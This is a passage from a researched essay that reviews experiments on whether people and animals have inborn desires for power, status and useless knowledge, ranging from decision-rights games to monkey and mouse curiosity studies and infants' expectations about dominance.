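These experiments weaken any argument from the size of the genome but barely affect Turner's. Each pixel and each answer had a fixed place in the network, so the genomic network never had to find a concept that had formed somewhere unpredictable. The method also copied what one generation had learned into the genome of the next, which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. The inborn ability was narrow too, since the digit-recognising network learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a network that started out random. If signs of power changed as much as digits differ from clothing, an inborn detector for the old signs could be worse than having no detector.

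### Rewards that need no concept of power

An inborn reward can also avoid Turner's problem by not depending on any particular concept. A brain that learns by prediction has to compute its own errors, whether it is learning about trees or tax law. The genome could specify a reward for reducing those errors without specifying what the person will learn about. That would be a simple form of curiosity, so Turner's argument gives no reason to doubt that the desire for knowledge is inborn.

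In principle, a desire for power could work similarly. A brain might estimate how many different outcomes it could bring about and find a higher number more rewarding, whatever the outcomes were. Researchers call this quantity empowerment, and one of Turner's readers thought the fear of death follows from it, since a dead person can't bring about any outcomes. But a brain would have to compare many possible futures to estimate empowerment, whereas it already needs prediction errors to learn. The reader also gave no evidence that brains compute empowerment and find it rewarding.

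Apart from that possibility, Turner's argument makes an inborn reward for "power" in the abstract unlikely. It is compatible with inborn rewards for concrete signs of power, such as a smile, a frightened face or a rival stepping aside, which learning could then attach to particular people and situations. Someone born finding frightened faces rewarding might enjoy bullying a clerk, but would still have to learn or work out why a majority on the board is worth having.

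## Whether people want power and status that bring them nothing else

It is hard to tell whether the accountant wants a promotion for its own sake, because no real firm could give her all its other benefits without the post itself. Those benefits include contacts, a better CV and protection from whoever would have got the post instead. In 1938 Bertrand Russell proposed a way to tell politicians apart, in a passage quoted in *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025). A man who wants power as a means starts with measures that he wants to enact, while a man who wants only personal success adopts whatever programme seems likely to bring it. This test doesn't show that the second man wants power for its own sake, since he may want the salary.

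Economists have therefore designed games that remove the uses of power one at a time. The reasoning is much the same as in the outcome-devaluation experiments on rats. If people pay for a right to decide, knowing that it can't improve anything else they care about, then calculating what they would gain in that particular case can't fully explain their choice.

### Reluctance to delegate

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) studied a game in which a principal can keep authority or delegate it to an agent. Principals often kept it even when they would have earned more by delegating. Those in control also put in more effort than was worthwhile, while many subordinates put in less than was in their own interest.

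This is suggestive, but a principal might keep control because she distrusts the agent, dislikes risk, or hates giving up anything she already has. In a lecture on the same research, Fehr (2010) reported that people who were more averse to losses held on to authority more, and suggested that loss aversion was a key reason for authority's appeal. An executive could then refuse to share her budget even if she had never wanted one before she got it.

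### Putting a price on the right to decide

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) introduced an experiment to measure how much people value a decision right beyond the outcomes it secures. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) repeated the experiment in France and Japan.

In one of the ten games, the principal and the agent each favour a different project. If the principal's project succeeds, she gets 220 points and the agent gets 190. If the agent's project succeeds, she gets 190 and the agent gets 220. If the chosen project fails, each gets 100. Whoever holds the decision right picks the project and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of success. Only that player gives up points for the effort, losing 0.01 times the square of the effort level.

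The method is easiest to follow with an invented principal who cares only about her own average payment:

1. She picks her own project and an effort of 50, in case she keeps the right. The effort costs 25, so she would get either 195 or 75, with equal chances. The average is 135.
2. She also states the lowest effort from the agent at which she would let him decide. She expects him to pick his own project, which would pay her 190 or 100. If he put in 39, her average would again be about 135, so money alone would put her threshold there. She asks for 60, which would give her an average of 154.
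3. The agent chooses his effort without knowing her threshold. He gets the right if his effort is at least 60, and otherwise she keeps it. Her threshold settles only who decides, and cannot make him work harder, so she has no reason to misstate it.
4. Later, the researchers show her two lotteries without telling her that they come from her own choices. One pays 195 or 75 with equal chances, and the other pays 190 with a 60% chance and 100 otherwise. She states the smallest certain sum that she would accept in place of each, and answers 135 and 154.
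5. Her threshold of 60 meant that she was indifferent between deciding and delegating at that point. Yet the delegation lottery is worth 19 points more to her, so deciding for herself must have been worth 19 points.

In general,

intrinsic value = ce(delegation lottery) − ce(control lottery)

where ce, the certainty equivalent, is the sum from step 4. Real people do not care only about averages, and that is why the researchers ask for these sums instead of calculating them. A cautious principal will be just as cautious about the lotteries, so her dislike of risk cancels out. The lotteries also pay another participant whatever the agent would have received, so generosity and envy cancel out too. To encourage honest answers, a computer draws a random sum. If it is at least as high as the sum she stated, she receives it, and otherwise she plays the lottery.

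Ferreira and colleagues calculate from the original data that Swiss participants valued the right at 27 points on average, or about 70 cents at the rate Ferreira's team paid in France. Bartling and colleagues argued that neither loss aversion nor an illusion of control explained the result. *Decision Rights* (Neri and Rommeswinkel, 2014) reports that Bartling and colleagues also found that people valued the right more when the stakes were higher and when the two players' interests were closer together. The second finding is surprising if people enjoy imposing their will, because they would value the right most when the other player wanted something different.

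### Control over whom?

A principal who keeps the right to decide affects the agent's earnings and prevents the agent from affecting hers. Bartling and colleagues could not tell which of these she valued. To find out, Ferreira and colleagues ran three versions of the game and analyzed data from 274 principals. In the first version, the agent was a person. In the second, a computer program replaced the agent and nobody else was involved. In the third, the program made the agent's decisions, but a person who had no say received the agent's earnings.

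These are the average values of the decision right, in points:

| | Human agent | Program deciding for a person | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **France** | 41 | 42 | 37 |
| **Japan** | 19 | 31 | 41 |

If people want power over others, they should value the right more when the program decides for a person than when it is alone. French principals valued it about 6 points more, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and Japanese principals valued it about 9 points less. If people dislike being subject to someone else's decision, they should value the right most when the agent is human, but neither country's principals did. Only self-reliance, Ferreira and colleagues' term for the desire to carry out one's own decision, had reliable support. An accountant with this motive would insist on preparing the accounts herself even if the alternative were software.

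Each figure in the table comes from only about 40 to 60 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest liking for power. Ferreira and colleagues also warn that people may value power for the status and recognition it brings, which the game leaves out. Some principals may also have asked for too much effort simply because the task was difficult. The researchers allowed for differences in cognitive ability and the illusion of control, but they admit that the game is abstract and demanding.

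Neri and Rommeswinkel reached a different conclusion with a card game. For each of two players, one card is good and the other is bad, and either is equally likely to be the good one. Player 1 bids between 0 and 100 for the right to choose a card, which determines both players' payoffs. The computer then draws a number. If Player 1's bid is at least that high, he pays the number drawn and chooses. Otherwise, Player 2 chooses from another box. Each player learns which card is good for himself only after the bidding, and never learns which is good for the other player.

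In one round, Player 1's good card pays 100 and his bad card pays 30. He gets 100 if he chooses, but 65 on average if Player 2 chooses, because Player 2 cannot see which card he prefers. The right to choose is therefore worth 35 points to someone who doesn't mind risk. Neri and Rommeswinkel measured each player's attitude to risk in a separate game, used it to predict his bids, and compared those predictions with his actual bids. They estimated that players valued the right by an additional amount equal to about 20% of the gap between the best and worst payoffs, which would be 14 points in this round.

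To explain that additional value, they defined freedom as the influence of a player's preferences on his own outcome. In its simplest form, their measure is

freedom = Σ θ(o, t) × log₂[θ(o | t) / θ(o)]

Here t is the card Player 1 prefers, o is the card that someone chooses, and θ is a probability, with the sum taken over every combination of t and o. When Player 1 chooses, each card has a probability of 1/2 overall but a probability of 1 if it is the one he prefers, so his freedom is log₂ 2 = 1. When Player 2 chooses, the probability is 1/2 whichever card Player 1 prefers, so Player 1's freedom is log₂ 1 = 0. Power and interference have the same formula, but power uses Player 1's preferences and Player 2's outcome, while interference uses Player 2's preferences and Player 1's outcome.

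The researchers then varied what Player 1 gained by winning the right. In some rounds, Player 2 received 70 whichever card Player 1 chose, so winning the right gave Player 1 no power. In another treatment, Player 1's box held just one card, so winning gave him neither power nor a choice and only stopped Player 2 from deciding for him. A dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of between 56% and 77% of participants, depending on the treatment and analysis. The researchers found only weak evidence that people valued freedom or power.

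One experiment points to self-reliance and the other to a dislike of interference. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the desire to carry out a decision already made may crowd out the wish for independence. The timing of the games fits this suggestion. In Ferreira's experiment, principals chose a project and an effort level before they knew who would decide, so losing the decision right meant having their own plan discarded. Neri and Rommeswinkel's players had no such plan, because they bid before they knew which card they wanted.

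Some people also seem to care about producing a solution themselves. In one treatment described in *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, about 14% of participants resisted a paternalist who could not observe their resistance. Since they could not have been trying to send him a message, the paper concludes that they wanted to be the author of the solution. It also cites research in which people were unwilling to use an algorithm that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly influence its result.

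Psychologists have found a similar pattern in what people say about power. *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers et al., 2016) reported nine studies of why people desire power. People wanted it more when they experienced it as autonomy, but not when they experienced it as influence over others. Gaining autonomy also reduced their desire for power, while gaining influence did not. Someone may therefore compete for a leadership job mainly because she dislikes having a boss, in which case she might be just as happy working for herself.

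### Paying to decide for other people

In all these games the principal's own earnings were at stake, so concern about them could have hidden a weaker interest in controlling others. Pikulina and Tergiman tested for this interest directly in *Preferences for Power* (2020). In their "Power Game", a substantial fraction of people accepted a lower payoff in exchange for power over someone else's, although the power brought them no benefit. Pikulina and Tergiman concluded that neither concern for the other person's welfare nor confusion explained this choice. People valued power more when they directly determined the other person's outcome, and how much they valued it also depended on how much discretion they had and on their relationship with that person.

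Everyone in the Power Game started with some influence over the other player, so the game measured the desire for more. Gomez-Martinez and Herz asked whether people would pay to have some influence rather than none. They recruited 1,800 people online in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal, and asked them to divide money between strangers.

Each participant first made ten choices between two ways of paying a pair of strangers. One option gave each stranger 2,000 points. The other gave the first stranger 3,000 points and the second a different amount, which a computer program adjusted from round to round until it found the amount that made the participant indifferent between the two options. For example, someone might be indifferent between paying them 2,000 each and paying them 3,000 and 1,600.

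The participant was then shown the same two divisions for a new pair of strangers. She could choose the division herself or leave the choice to another person, and the price of choosing varied between −500 and 500 points (a negative price was a bonus for choosing). Her own earnings did not depend on which division the strangers got, and she could not gain status because the choice was private. Since she was indifferent between the divisions, she had no reason to pay unless she valued making the choice.

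The program found a point of indifference for 1,514 people, who responded as follows:

| | Share of participants | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid to choose** | 41.4% | 163.5 points |
| **Would pay nothing either way** | 39.8% | 0 |
| **Paid to avoid choosing** | 18.8% | 93.9 points |

Participants had 2,000 points to spend in this part of the experiment, and 1,200 points were worth £1. Those who paid to choose gave up about 14 pence on average, and the average over everyone was about 4 pence. These are tiny sums, and people might be less willing to pay for empty power if it cost them a week's wages. A hidden preference between the divisions does not seem to explain the result, because the 1,005 people whose earlier choices were perfectly consistent still gave up 43.9 points on average, compared with 49.9 in the full sample.

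Gomez-Martinez and Herz argue that their design rules out autonomy as a motive, because the participant's own earnings do not depend on the choice. It does not rule out self-reliance as Ferreira and colleagues define it, since a person can want to carry out her own decision even when it concerns strangers. She may also find choosing more interesting than leaving the choice to somebody else. A version in which the choice affected nobody would help to separate these motives from a desire for power. *Allure of Power* (2025) begins to do this by comparing a game about money, based on Pikulina and Tergiman's, with a control game about points. It also examines how often people buy power and then do not use it.

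People who paid more to choose gave less weight to equality when they divided the money. On average, they also had a better opinion of army rule and of strong leaders who do not have to bother with parliament or elections, and they scored higher on a scale of support for hierarchy between groups. These are correlations, but boredom would not easily explain them, and they suggest that the small payments reflect something about how people regard power outside the game.

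Together, the experiments suggest that most people value control over their own affairs and a large minority also value control over others for its own sake. Nearly one person in five would rather not have control over others, even if they must give something up to avoid it. If humans have a general drive for power, it must be weak enough or variable enough to allow for all these preferences.

### Status without its uses

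Status is harder than power to separate from its other benefits, because it consists of how other people treat someone and so, unlike power, can't be exercised in private. Researchers can only make sure that being admired brings a person no further benefit.

Huberman, Loch and Önçüler (2004) tested whether people want status that brings them nothing else in *Status as a Valued Resource*. Participants played a game in which they could give up some of their expected earnings for a better chance of winning an early stage. The winner of that stage received a tag and applause, which did not help in the rest of the game. People gave up expected earnings for this recognition, so they did not value it only as a way to earn more.

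Applause may have had some value after the game if audience members were likely to meet the winner again. It is also pleasant in itself, and people may have been paying only for that pleasure. To distinguish a liking for applause from a liking for rank, an experiment would need to compare two conditions: one in which people are applauded for earning a mark of rank, and one in which everyone receives equally warm applause.

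Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed research from several fields in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* They defined status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, which is close to prestige and excludes rank gained by fear. They reasoned that if the desire for status is fundamental, status should affect people's well-being and health, and people should pursue it in many ways and react strongly when they might lose it. The desire should also appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, and should not simply derive from another motive. They concluded that the evidence met these criteria and that the desire for status is fundamental.

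That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, at least about where the desire comes from. People with low status could have poor health because they tend to have worse jobs and housing, which would also harm someone who wanted status only as a means. Anderson and colleagues argued that the desire does not derive from another motive mainly by distinguishing it from the need to belong. But status might get its appeal from many things at once, as Mill thought money did. The desire may also be learned, even if it appears in every culture.

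### Inborn, learned or carried in from outside

These experiments don't show how people came to want control or status. The participants were adults with decades of experience in which whoever made a decision usually got more of what they wanted. Control could have become rewarding through conditioned reinforcement, and a few hours in an experiment where control is useless would not undo that.

This is especially likely because Ferreira and colleagues and Gomez-Martinez and Herz both told participants their results only at the end. Under the temporal-difference rule, a learned liking for control could not fade until participants saw their results, so they would keep paying at the same rate whether the liking was learned or inborn.

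Habit could be a simpler explanation of the results. Someone who has always done better by deciding for herself may follow the rule "keep control" in this game too, because checking whether it applies may not be worth the effort for 14 pence. Her payment would then reflect a habit that was useful elsewhere rather than a final goal. But habit less naturally explains why people would bid for a right they have never held, in a game they have never played, at a price that changes every round. It also does not explain why some people pay to avoid choosing, unless they have learned that those who decide for others get the blame.

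Researchers could test these explanations by running the games for weeks and telling people after each round that control had gained them nothing. A habit should weaken once people noticed it was costing them money. A learned liking should fade more slowly, while an inborn one should level off above zero. It would be hard to remove every other reward, such as a feeling of competence.

Differences between countries don't settle the question either. On average, Mexican participants in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment would pay more than three times as much as Americans to choose. The gap could reflect what people in each country have learned about power, or who signs up for paid online studies there.

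Participants in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment could not see the strangers, so they saw nobody smile, look frightened or step aside, which are the concrete signs of power that could plausibly be innately rewarding. People who paid to choose must have been responding to the thought of deciding. If Turner's argument is right, that thought could have become attractive only through learning or some more general reward. Self-reliance is a better candidate for an inborn reward. To control movement, a brain already has to compare intended and actual results, and a genome could make a match between them rewarding without specifying any concept of power. Carrying out any plan would then be satisfying, including a plan for dividing money between strangers.

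## Whether people and animals want knowledge they cannot use

Knowledge is easier to separate from its uses than power is. Any decision changes what happens to somebody, but researchers can fix a result in advance, let people choose whether to learn it early, and make sure that nobody can act on it. They can offer the same choice to rats and pigeons, which have not been taught to value learning.

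### What a forecast is worth

Suppose the accountant is organising a charity fair. In a garden, it will raise £1,000 if the day is dry and £200 if it rains. In a hall, it will raise £600 in any weather. The chance of rain is 40%, so the garden would raise 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 200 = £680 on average, and without a forecast she should choose it. With a perfect forecast, she could use the garden if it is going to be dry and the hall if it is going to rain. The fair would then raise 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 600 = £840 on average, so the forecast is worth £160. In general,

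instrumental value = expected result of deciding with the news − expected result of deciding without it

Less reliable forecasts are worth less:

| How often the forecast is right, on wet and dry days alike | Average raised | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | £840 | £160 |
| **80%** | £760 | £80 |
| **60%** | £680 | £0 |

The last forecast is worthless even though it contains some information. When it predicts rain, the day is equally likely to be dry or wet, so the garden would raise £600 on average, the same as the hall. A perfect forecast is also worthless if she has already paid for the garden, can't cancel and has nothing else to decide, though many people in her position would still look at it.

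### Monkeys that chose early news

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, offered two macaque monkeys information they could not use. A monkey chose one of two coloured targets by looking at it, and a few seconds later it received a large or a small drink of water. Both sizes were equally likely whichever colour it chose. After one colour, a shape appeared that showed which drink was coming, while the shape that appeared after the other colour was random. Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other nearly always.

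The researchers added a second shape that always revealed the size of the drink well before it arrived, because a monkey that knows a large drink is coming might be able to prepare to enjoy it, for instance by tensing its cheeks. The monkeys could now choose only between finding out immediately and slightly later, and they still preferred to find out immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, both monkeys switched to the newly informative one. If they had been choosing out of habit, they would have stayed with the old colour, so they seem to have wanted what the informative colour brought.

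The researchers also recorded from 47 neurons that they took to be dopamine neurons. Such neurons fire in a burst when something is better than expected and briefly fall silent when it is worse, a pattern that resembles the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. They responded this way to the water and to the targets, firing more for the target that led to news. This response was stronger in the monkey that chose news more often. The neurons therefore responded to the prospect of news much as they did to the prospect of water. But dopamine neurons also respond to signals whose value an animal has learned, so the recordings don't show that monkeys are born wanting news.

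Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, measured how much water monkeys would give up to learn the result of a gamble early. According to a University of Rochester press release, the monkeys chose a gamble that revealed its result immediately even when it offered up to 25% less water than one that delayed the result. Their preference for early news was stronger when more water was at stake. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region involved in valuing options, represented the amount of water and the value of the news separately. This is some evidence that the monkeys were not simply mistaking news for extra water.

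Other species make similar choices. Bussell, Badman and colleagues found that mice gave up water to smell an odour that signalled whether a reward was coming. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *To know or not to know?*, review experiments in which rats, pigeons and starlings also preferred the informative option. Pigeons and starlings did so even when it yielded a fifth as much food on average. Goldfish showed no preference.

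### What people will pay or risk

In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) adapted the monkeys' task for 80 people. In each round, a participant had an even chance of winning 20 cents. She chose one of two sets of five cards, then watched the cards turn over one by one while she waited for the result. In the informative set, a majority of black cards meant she had won and a majority of red cards meant she had lost. In the other set, the colours were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the researchers deducted only if she won. At the highest price, choosing it lowered her average payment from 10 cents to 7.5.

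The researchers had told participants that their choice of cards could not affect the result. Someone who cared only about money should have had no preference when the informative cards were free, and should never have paid for them. In the first of two experiments, people clearly preferred the free information and sometimes paid even the highest price. They chose the informative cards in 44% of rounds overall and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings.

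Bennett and colleagues explained these choices with a model in which people find waiting in uncertainty unpleasant, some more than others. For 37 of the 40 participants in that experiment, it fitted better than a model in which information had only instrumental value. In the second experiment, people chose the informative cards more often when the cards turned over faster. Speed had a much smaller effect than price, but its effect is consistent with people wanting to end their uncertainty.

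Each person in the first experiment made about 110 choices, and their interest in the news did not change significantly from beginning to end. This persistence does not show that the desire for news is inborn. A learned liking for useless control should fade as people see that it gains them nothing, but here money did follow the good news, so someone who had learned to enjoy signs of a win would have had no reason to stop enjoying them.

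People will also accept pain to get information they cannot use. In the experiment reported in *When knowledge hurts*, participants could accept pain to learn the outcome of a predetermined coin flip immediately. They accepted even high pain in nearly half the trials, and were more willing to accept pain when the possible rewards were larger or further apart.

In all these experiments the news concerned a reward. *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020) studied curiosity about the secrets behind magic tricks, which would bring no reward. Participants watched a short video of a trick and rated how curious they were about the solution. A wheel of fortune then showed their chance of winning, from one in six to five in six, and they decided whether to gamble. A win made them more likely to learn the secret after the session, and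 a loss made them more likely to receive electric shocks. In other rounds they gambled for food, having not eaten for at least two hours.

In the first experiment, with 32 people, greater curiosity made participants more willing to gamble at any given risk of a shock. Appetite for the food had a similar effect. In a second experiment, with 29 people, the researchers found no sign that curiosity merely made people too optimistic about their chances. They then scanned the brains of 61 people, about half of whom saw trivia questions instead of tricks. The striatum, a region involved in reward and choice, was more active when participants accepted a gamble, whether for an answer or for food, than when they refused.

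The shocks were uncomfortable but not painful, and in the end the researchers did not deliver any, although most participants had expected them. People could also have wanted the secret so they could tell their friends. The overlap with hunger is weaker evidence for an inborn desire than it seems. Bennett and colleagues note that the brain also processes money and useless information in similar ways, and nobody is born wanting money, so a learned desire can evidently use the same circuits as hunger.

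### A taste for good news

An animal that chooses the informative option may want to know what is coming, or it may like the sign that means a large reward. Suppose it has learned to value a sign of food at 1 and a sign of no food at 0. If the two are equally likely, the informative option's signs are worth 0.5 on average. The uninformative option's sign comes before food half the time, so its learned value is also 0.5, and the simple temporal-difference rule predicts no preference. But if the animal pays little attention to bad news and values the no-food sign at, for example, 0.2, the informative option is worth 0.6 and the animal will choose it.

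Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka accept that this kind of conditioned reinforcement could explain their results. If so, their monkeys wanted the informative shape much as Wolfe's chimpanzees wanted poker chips. Another explanation is that animals want to know a reward is coming because they enjoy looking forward to it. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* uses a model based on this idea to account for an experiment with three targets. The monkeys preferred a target that always gave advance news about the reward to one that gave it half the time, and preferred that one to a target that never did.

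One way to separate these motives is to test whether animals still want information when it can't bring a sign of good news. Animals that dislike uncertainty itself should still want it. According to Ajuwon and colleagues, pigeons do not seem interested when only bad outcomes are clearly signalled, but rats preferred the informative option even when no conspicuous signal announced food. Goldfish learn by conditioning as other animals do, so their lack of interest suggests that conditioning alone may not be enough to produce the preference, though one negative result in one species could have many causes.

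Macaques have given up some of their drink to find out what they would have won from a gamble they turned down. They never learn from this that a drink is coming, so a desire for good news does not easily explain why they wanted to know. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (2016) concludes that both the desire to reduce uncertainty and the desire for good news guide monkeys when they search for signals of reward. Ajuwon and colleagues think the same may be true of rats. It is less clear that pigeons want anything more than good news.

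### Puzzles and new objects

Animals also explore when no reward is at stake. In 1950 the American psychologist Harry Harlow reported that monkeys would solve mechanical puzzles without a reward. Ajuwon and colleagues cite this work as showing that monkeys return to such puzzles over many days. They also describe rats that learned the layout of a maze with no food in it and spent more time in its unfamiliar parts. A caged monkey has little else to do and may work at a latch to relieve boredom, but it is very unlikely to be doing so to find out whether a drink is coming.

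Better evidence for an inborn mechanism comes from experiments that alter the brain directly. Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues (2021), in *A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior*, studied mice that were free to inspect objects and other mice. They found that inhibitory neurons in part of the zona incerta, a small region deep in the brain, are essential to the decision to investigate. These neurons receive signals from the front of the cortex and inhibit a region of the midbrain. According to *Seeking motivation and reward*, activating this pathway increased thorough investigation and switching it off reduced it, but neither changed more superficial investigation. Ajuwon and colleagues add that stimulation could make the mice prefer a new object to food.

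Monkeys have a similar system. *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking* reports that many neurons in the monkeys' zona incerta became active when the animals expected a new object, before their eyes moved. Weakly stimulating the region helped the monkeys shift their gaze, and inactivating it made them seek novelty less. Neither the lateral habenula nor many of the dopamine neurons usually associated with reward appeared to control this behaviour. By contrast, Washington University in St. Louis' *Key regulator of decision-making pinpointed in brain* identifies the lateral habenula as the regulator of decisions in which monkeys weigh information about the future against physical rewards. The desire to see something new and the desire for news of a reward therefore depend on partly different circuits, so doubts about the second need not apply to the first.

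A reward for novelty, like one for reducing prediction errors, avoids Turner's problem. In monkeys, the signal that something is unfamiliar could come from a part of the cortex that is important for recognising and remembering objects, because it feeds into the zona incerta. The animals in these experiments were not newborns, so experience may have shaped how their circuits worked. But it would be surprising if mice and monkeys had each learned from scratch to use the same small region to investigate new things.

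### Usefulness and avoidance

Even curiosity about useless facts often depends on what would normally be useful. The monkeys wanted information more when the stakes were higher, and in everyday life it is usually more useful to learn early about large rewards than about small ones. When people could buy information that might improve their bets in a lottery, their purchases reflected both its practical value and the pleasure of anticipation. An inborn reward might have evolved to track usefulness, but a person could also learn the same pattern after often benefiting from knowing about important things.

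People sometimes refuse information even when it is free. *Information Avoidance* (2017), by Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein, reviews many examples. Some investors look at their portfolios less often when markets fall, and many people with a family history of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, decline a test that would tell them whether they carry the gene. If people simply wanted less uncertainty, such a test should strongly appeal to them.

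Avoidance is also hard for the purely instrumental account to explain. The test could help someone decide whether to have children or when to retire, and free information never makes a calculating person's options worse. Those who decline it seem to care about how it would feel to know. This suggests that people value knowledge partly for its own sake, and that this value can be negative. People may still have an inborn curiosity, just as someone who refuses disgusting food may still be hungry, but it competes with fear and hope. A theory with a single reward for reducing uncertainty is therefore too simple.

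### Why finding out might be pleasant

Hobbes called curiosity a lust of the mind, and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik took a similar comparison further in her 1998 essay *Explanation as Orgasm*. People have sex for pleasure, and usually not to have more descendants. Gopnik proposed that people likewise look for explanations because suddenly understanding something feels good, and that it feels good because ancestors who enjoyed it built more accurate pictures of what causes what, which they could use later.

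This fits Samuelson and Swinkels's theory that selection makes an action rewarding when the animal cannot foresee its full value. It also explains why someone might risk a shock to understand a magic trick. The trick contradicts her beliefs about coins or cards, and in ordinary life such a contradiction would be worth investigating. *Latent learning, cognitive maps, and curiosity* (Wang and Hayden, 2020) makes a similar argument about animals. It proposes that curiosity motivates latent learning, in which an animal learns about its surroundings without immediate reward, as rats do in an empty maze.

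If Gopnik is right, people should enjoy feeling that they understand something, whether or not they do. A satisfying but false theory could please them as much as a true one, just as sex remains pleasant when a couple uses contraception. The appeal of conspiracy theories is consistent with this. But people could also learn to enjoy understanding because it has so often helped them and earned them praise. Gopnik's proposal gives a good evolutionary reason for the pleasure to be inborn, but evidence from animals or young children is needed to tell whether it is.

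### Wanting to be able to do things

Curiosity may also be connected with a desire for empowerment, the quantity that one of Turner's readers thought could explain the fear of death. Researchers usually measure how far an agent's actions determine its future states as

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here s is the agent's current state, A is its action and S′ is the next state. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state. The maximum is over every way of choosing among the available actions.

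If a panel has four buttons and each reliably lights a different lamp, the person using it has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment over the lamps. If two of the buttons light the same lamp, she can bring about only three results and has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the lamps light at random whatever she presses, she has none. Empowerment doesn't involve reward functions, as Turner's definition of power does, or depend on which lamp she prefers, as Neri and Rommeswinkel's measure of freedom does.

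If the buttons have no labels, she has to press them to find out what they do. Someone who wants control has a reason to seek knowledge, and someone who is merely curious will gain control as she experiments. But the two motives can conflict. A curious person might watch the random lamps for a while because she can never tell which will light next, whereas a person who wanted control would leave once she realised that the buttons did nothing. Machine-learning researchers have built both motives into artificial agents.

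Brändle and colleagues (2023) used an alchemy game, in which players combine elements to create new ones, to test whether people seek empowerment. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* reports that adults tried to create elements that increased the number of reactions available to them. A player with this motive would rather make an element that reacts with ten others than one that reacts with a single other. The same paper describes work by Melnikoff and colleagues, who also found that adults maximised empowerment, and who linked it to "flow", the feeling of effortless mastery.

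Of all the experiments, these come closest to showing a desire for power in the broad sense. But a player who only wanted to see everything in the game would also choose elements with more reactions, because they are more useful for discovering others. Yiu and colleagues found that children and adults use empowerment as a clue to causal structure, so people may sometimes seek control because it helps them learn. The games also involve no other people. An inborn taste for empowerment could lead someone to enjoy tools, skills and money before it led them to enjoy giving orders. Nor would it explain why nearly one in five of Gomez-Martinez and Herz's participants would pay to avoid a choice.

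### Whether knowledge has the better claim

It is not clear that people want useless knowledge more than useless power. Participants in Bennett and colleagues' study gave up 2.9% of their available winnings for news they could not use, and participants in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's study gave up an average of about 2.5% of their points to decide for strangers. The games are too different for an exact comparison, but both amounts are small.

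The case for an innate drive is nevertheless stronger for knowledge than for power. The experiments on useless power tested adults who had spent decades learning that control is useful. In experiments on useless knowledge, several species of mammals and birds preferred to have it, and these animals had never learned from teachers or employers that knowledge brings respect. Researchers can also make a mouse more or less inquisitive by altering the activity of a particular brain circuit. Turner's argument against an inborn reward for power in general does not apply to an inborn reward for novelty.

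The strength of this advantage depends on the kind of knowledge. The evidence for an inborn interest is best for new objects and places. It is weaker for news about future rewards, where a learned liking for signs of reward can explain many of the results. These experiments provide little direct evidence about knowledge that takes years of study. An accountant who spends her evenings reading about medieval tax law may have started from the same curiosity as a mouse with a new object, but her interest could owe as much to a good teacher, praise for her first essay or the pleasure of knowing more than her colleagues.

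## What infants, heredity and hormones show about dominance

An inborn reward is more plausible for dominance than for other kinds of power, because even a baby can see one child step aside for another. Evidence for such a reward could include children competing for rank before they could have learned what it brings, genes that change how much people want rank, or a hormone or brain circuit that makes an animal work for rank when it brings nothing else. Researchers have studied children, genes, hormones and brain circuits, but they have mostly measured who recognises, reaches or wins a dominant position, which is easier to observe than who wants one.

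### Who gives way

*Big and Mighty* (Thomsen et al., 2011) tested whether babies expect the bigger of two rivals to win. The babies watched animations of a large block and a small one, each with an eye and a mouth. At first each block crossed a platform alone, one from the left and one from the right. Then both set off at once and met in the middle, where they bumped into each other and backed away three times. In one ending, the small block bowed until it lay flat and slid out of the way, and the large block continued across. In the other, the large block gave way.

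Babies tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so the researchers timed how long they kept watching after the picture froze. Sixteen infants aged 11 to 16 months watched for an average of 20 seconds when the large block gave way, and 12 seconds when the small one did. A second experiment compared four age groups, with 16 infants in each:

| Age | Large block gives way | Small block gives way |
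|---|---|---|
| **8 months** | 6.0 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
| **9 months** | 11.9 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| **10 months** | 21.7 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| **12–13 months** | 29.0 seconds | 18.0 seconds |

Only the oldest group's result is strong on its own. The 10-month-olds' result was barely significant in a test that looked for a difference only in the predicted direction, and the 9-month-olds' result fell just short of significance.

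The babies seem to have been responding to a contest between two agents, rather than to the bigger movement a large block makes when it bows. When a block bowed alone on the platform, infants looked for about the same time whether it was large (6.9 seconds) or small (6.3 seconds). And 10-month-olds did not look longer at the large block when it bowed behind the other's back, where the two were not in conflict.

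By ten months, babies have had time to learn something about contests. Thomsen suggests that they may have seen older siblings take toys from younger ones, though they would still have to recognise the similarity between a squabble over a toy and two blocks on a platform. Harvard Gazette's *Big thinkers* (2011) reports her view that people may be born with this understanding or develop it very early. Comparing firstborns with babies who have older siblings would help to decide between these possibilities.

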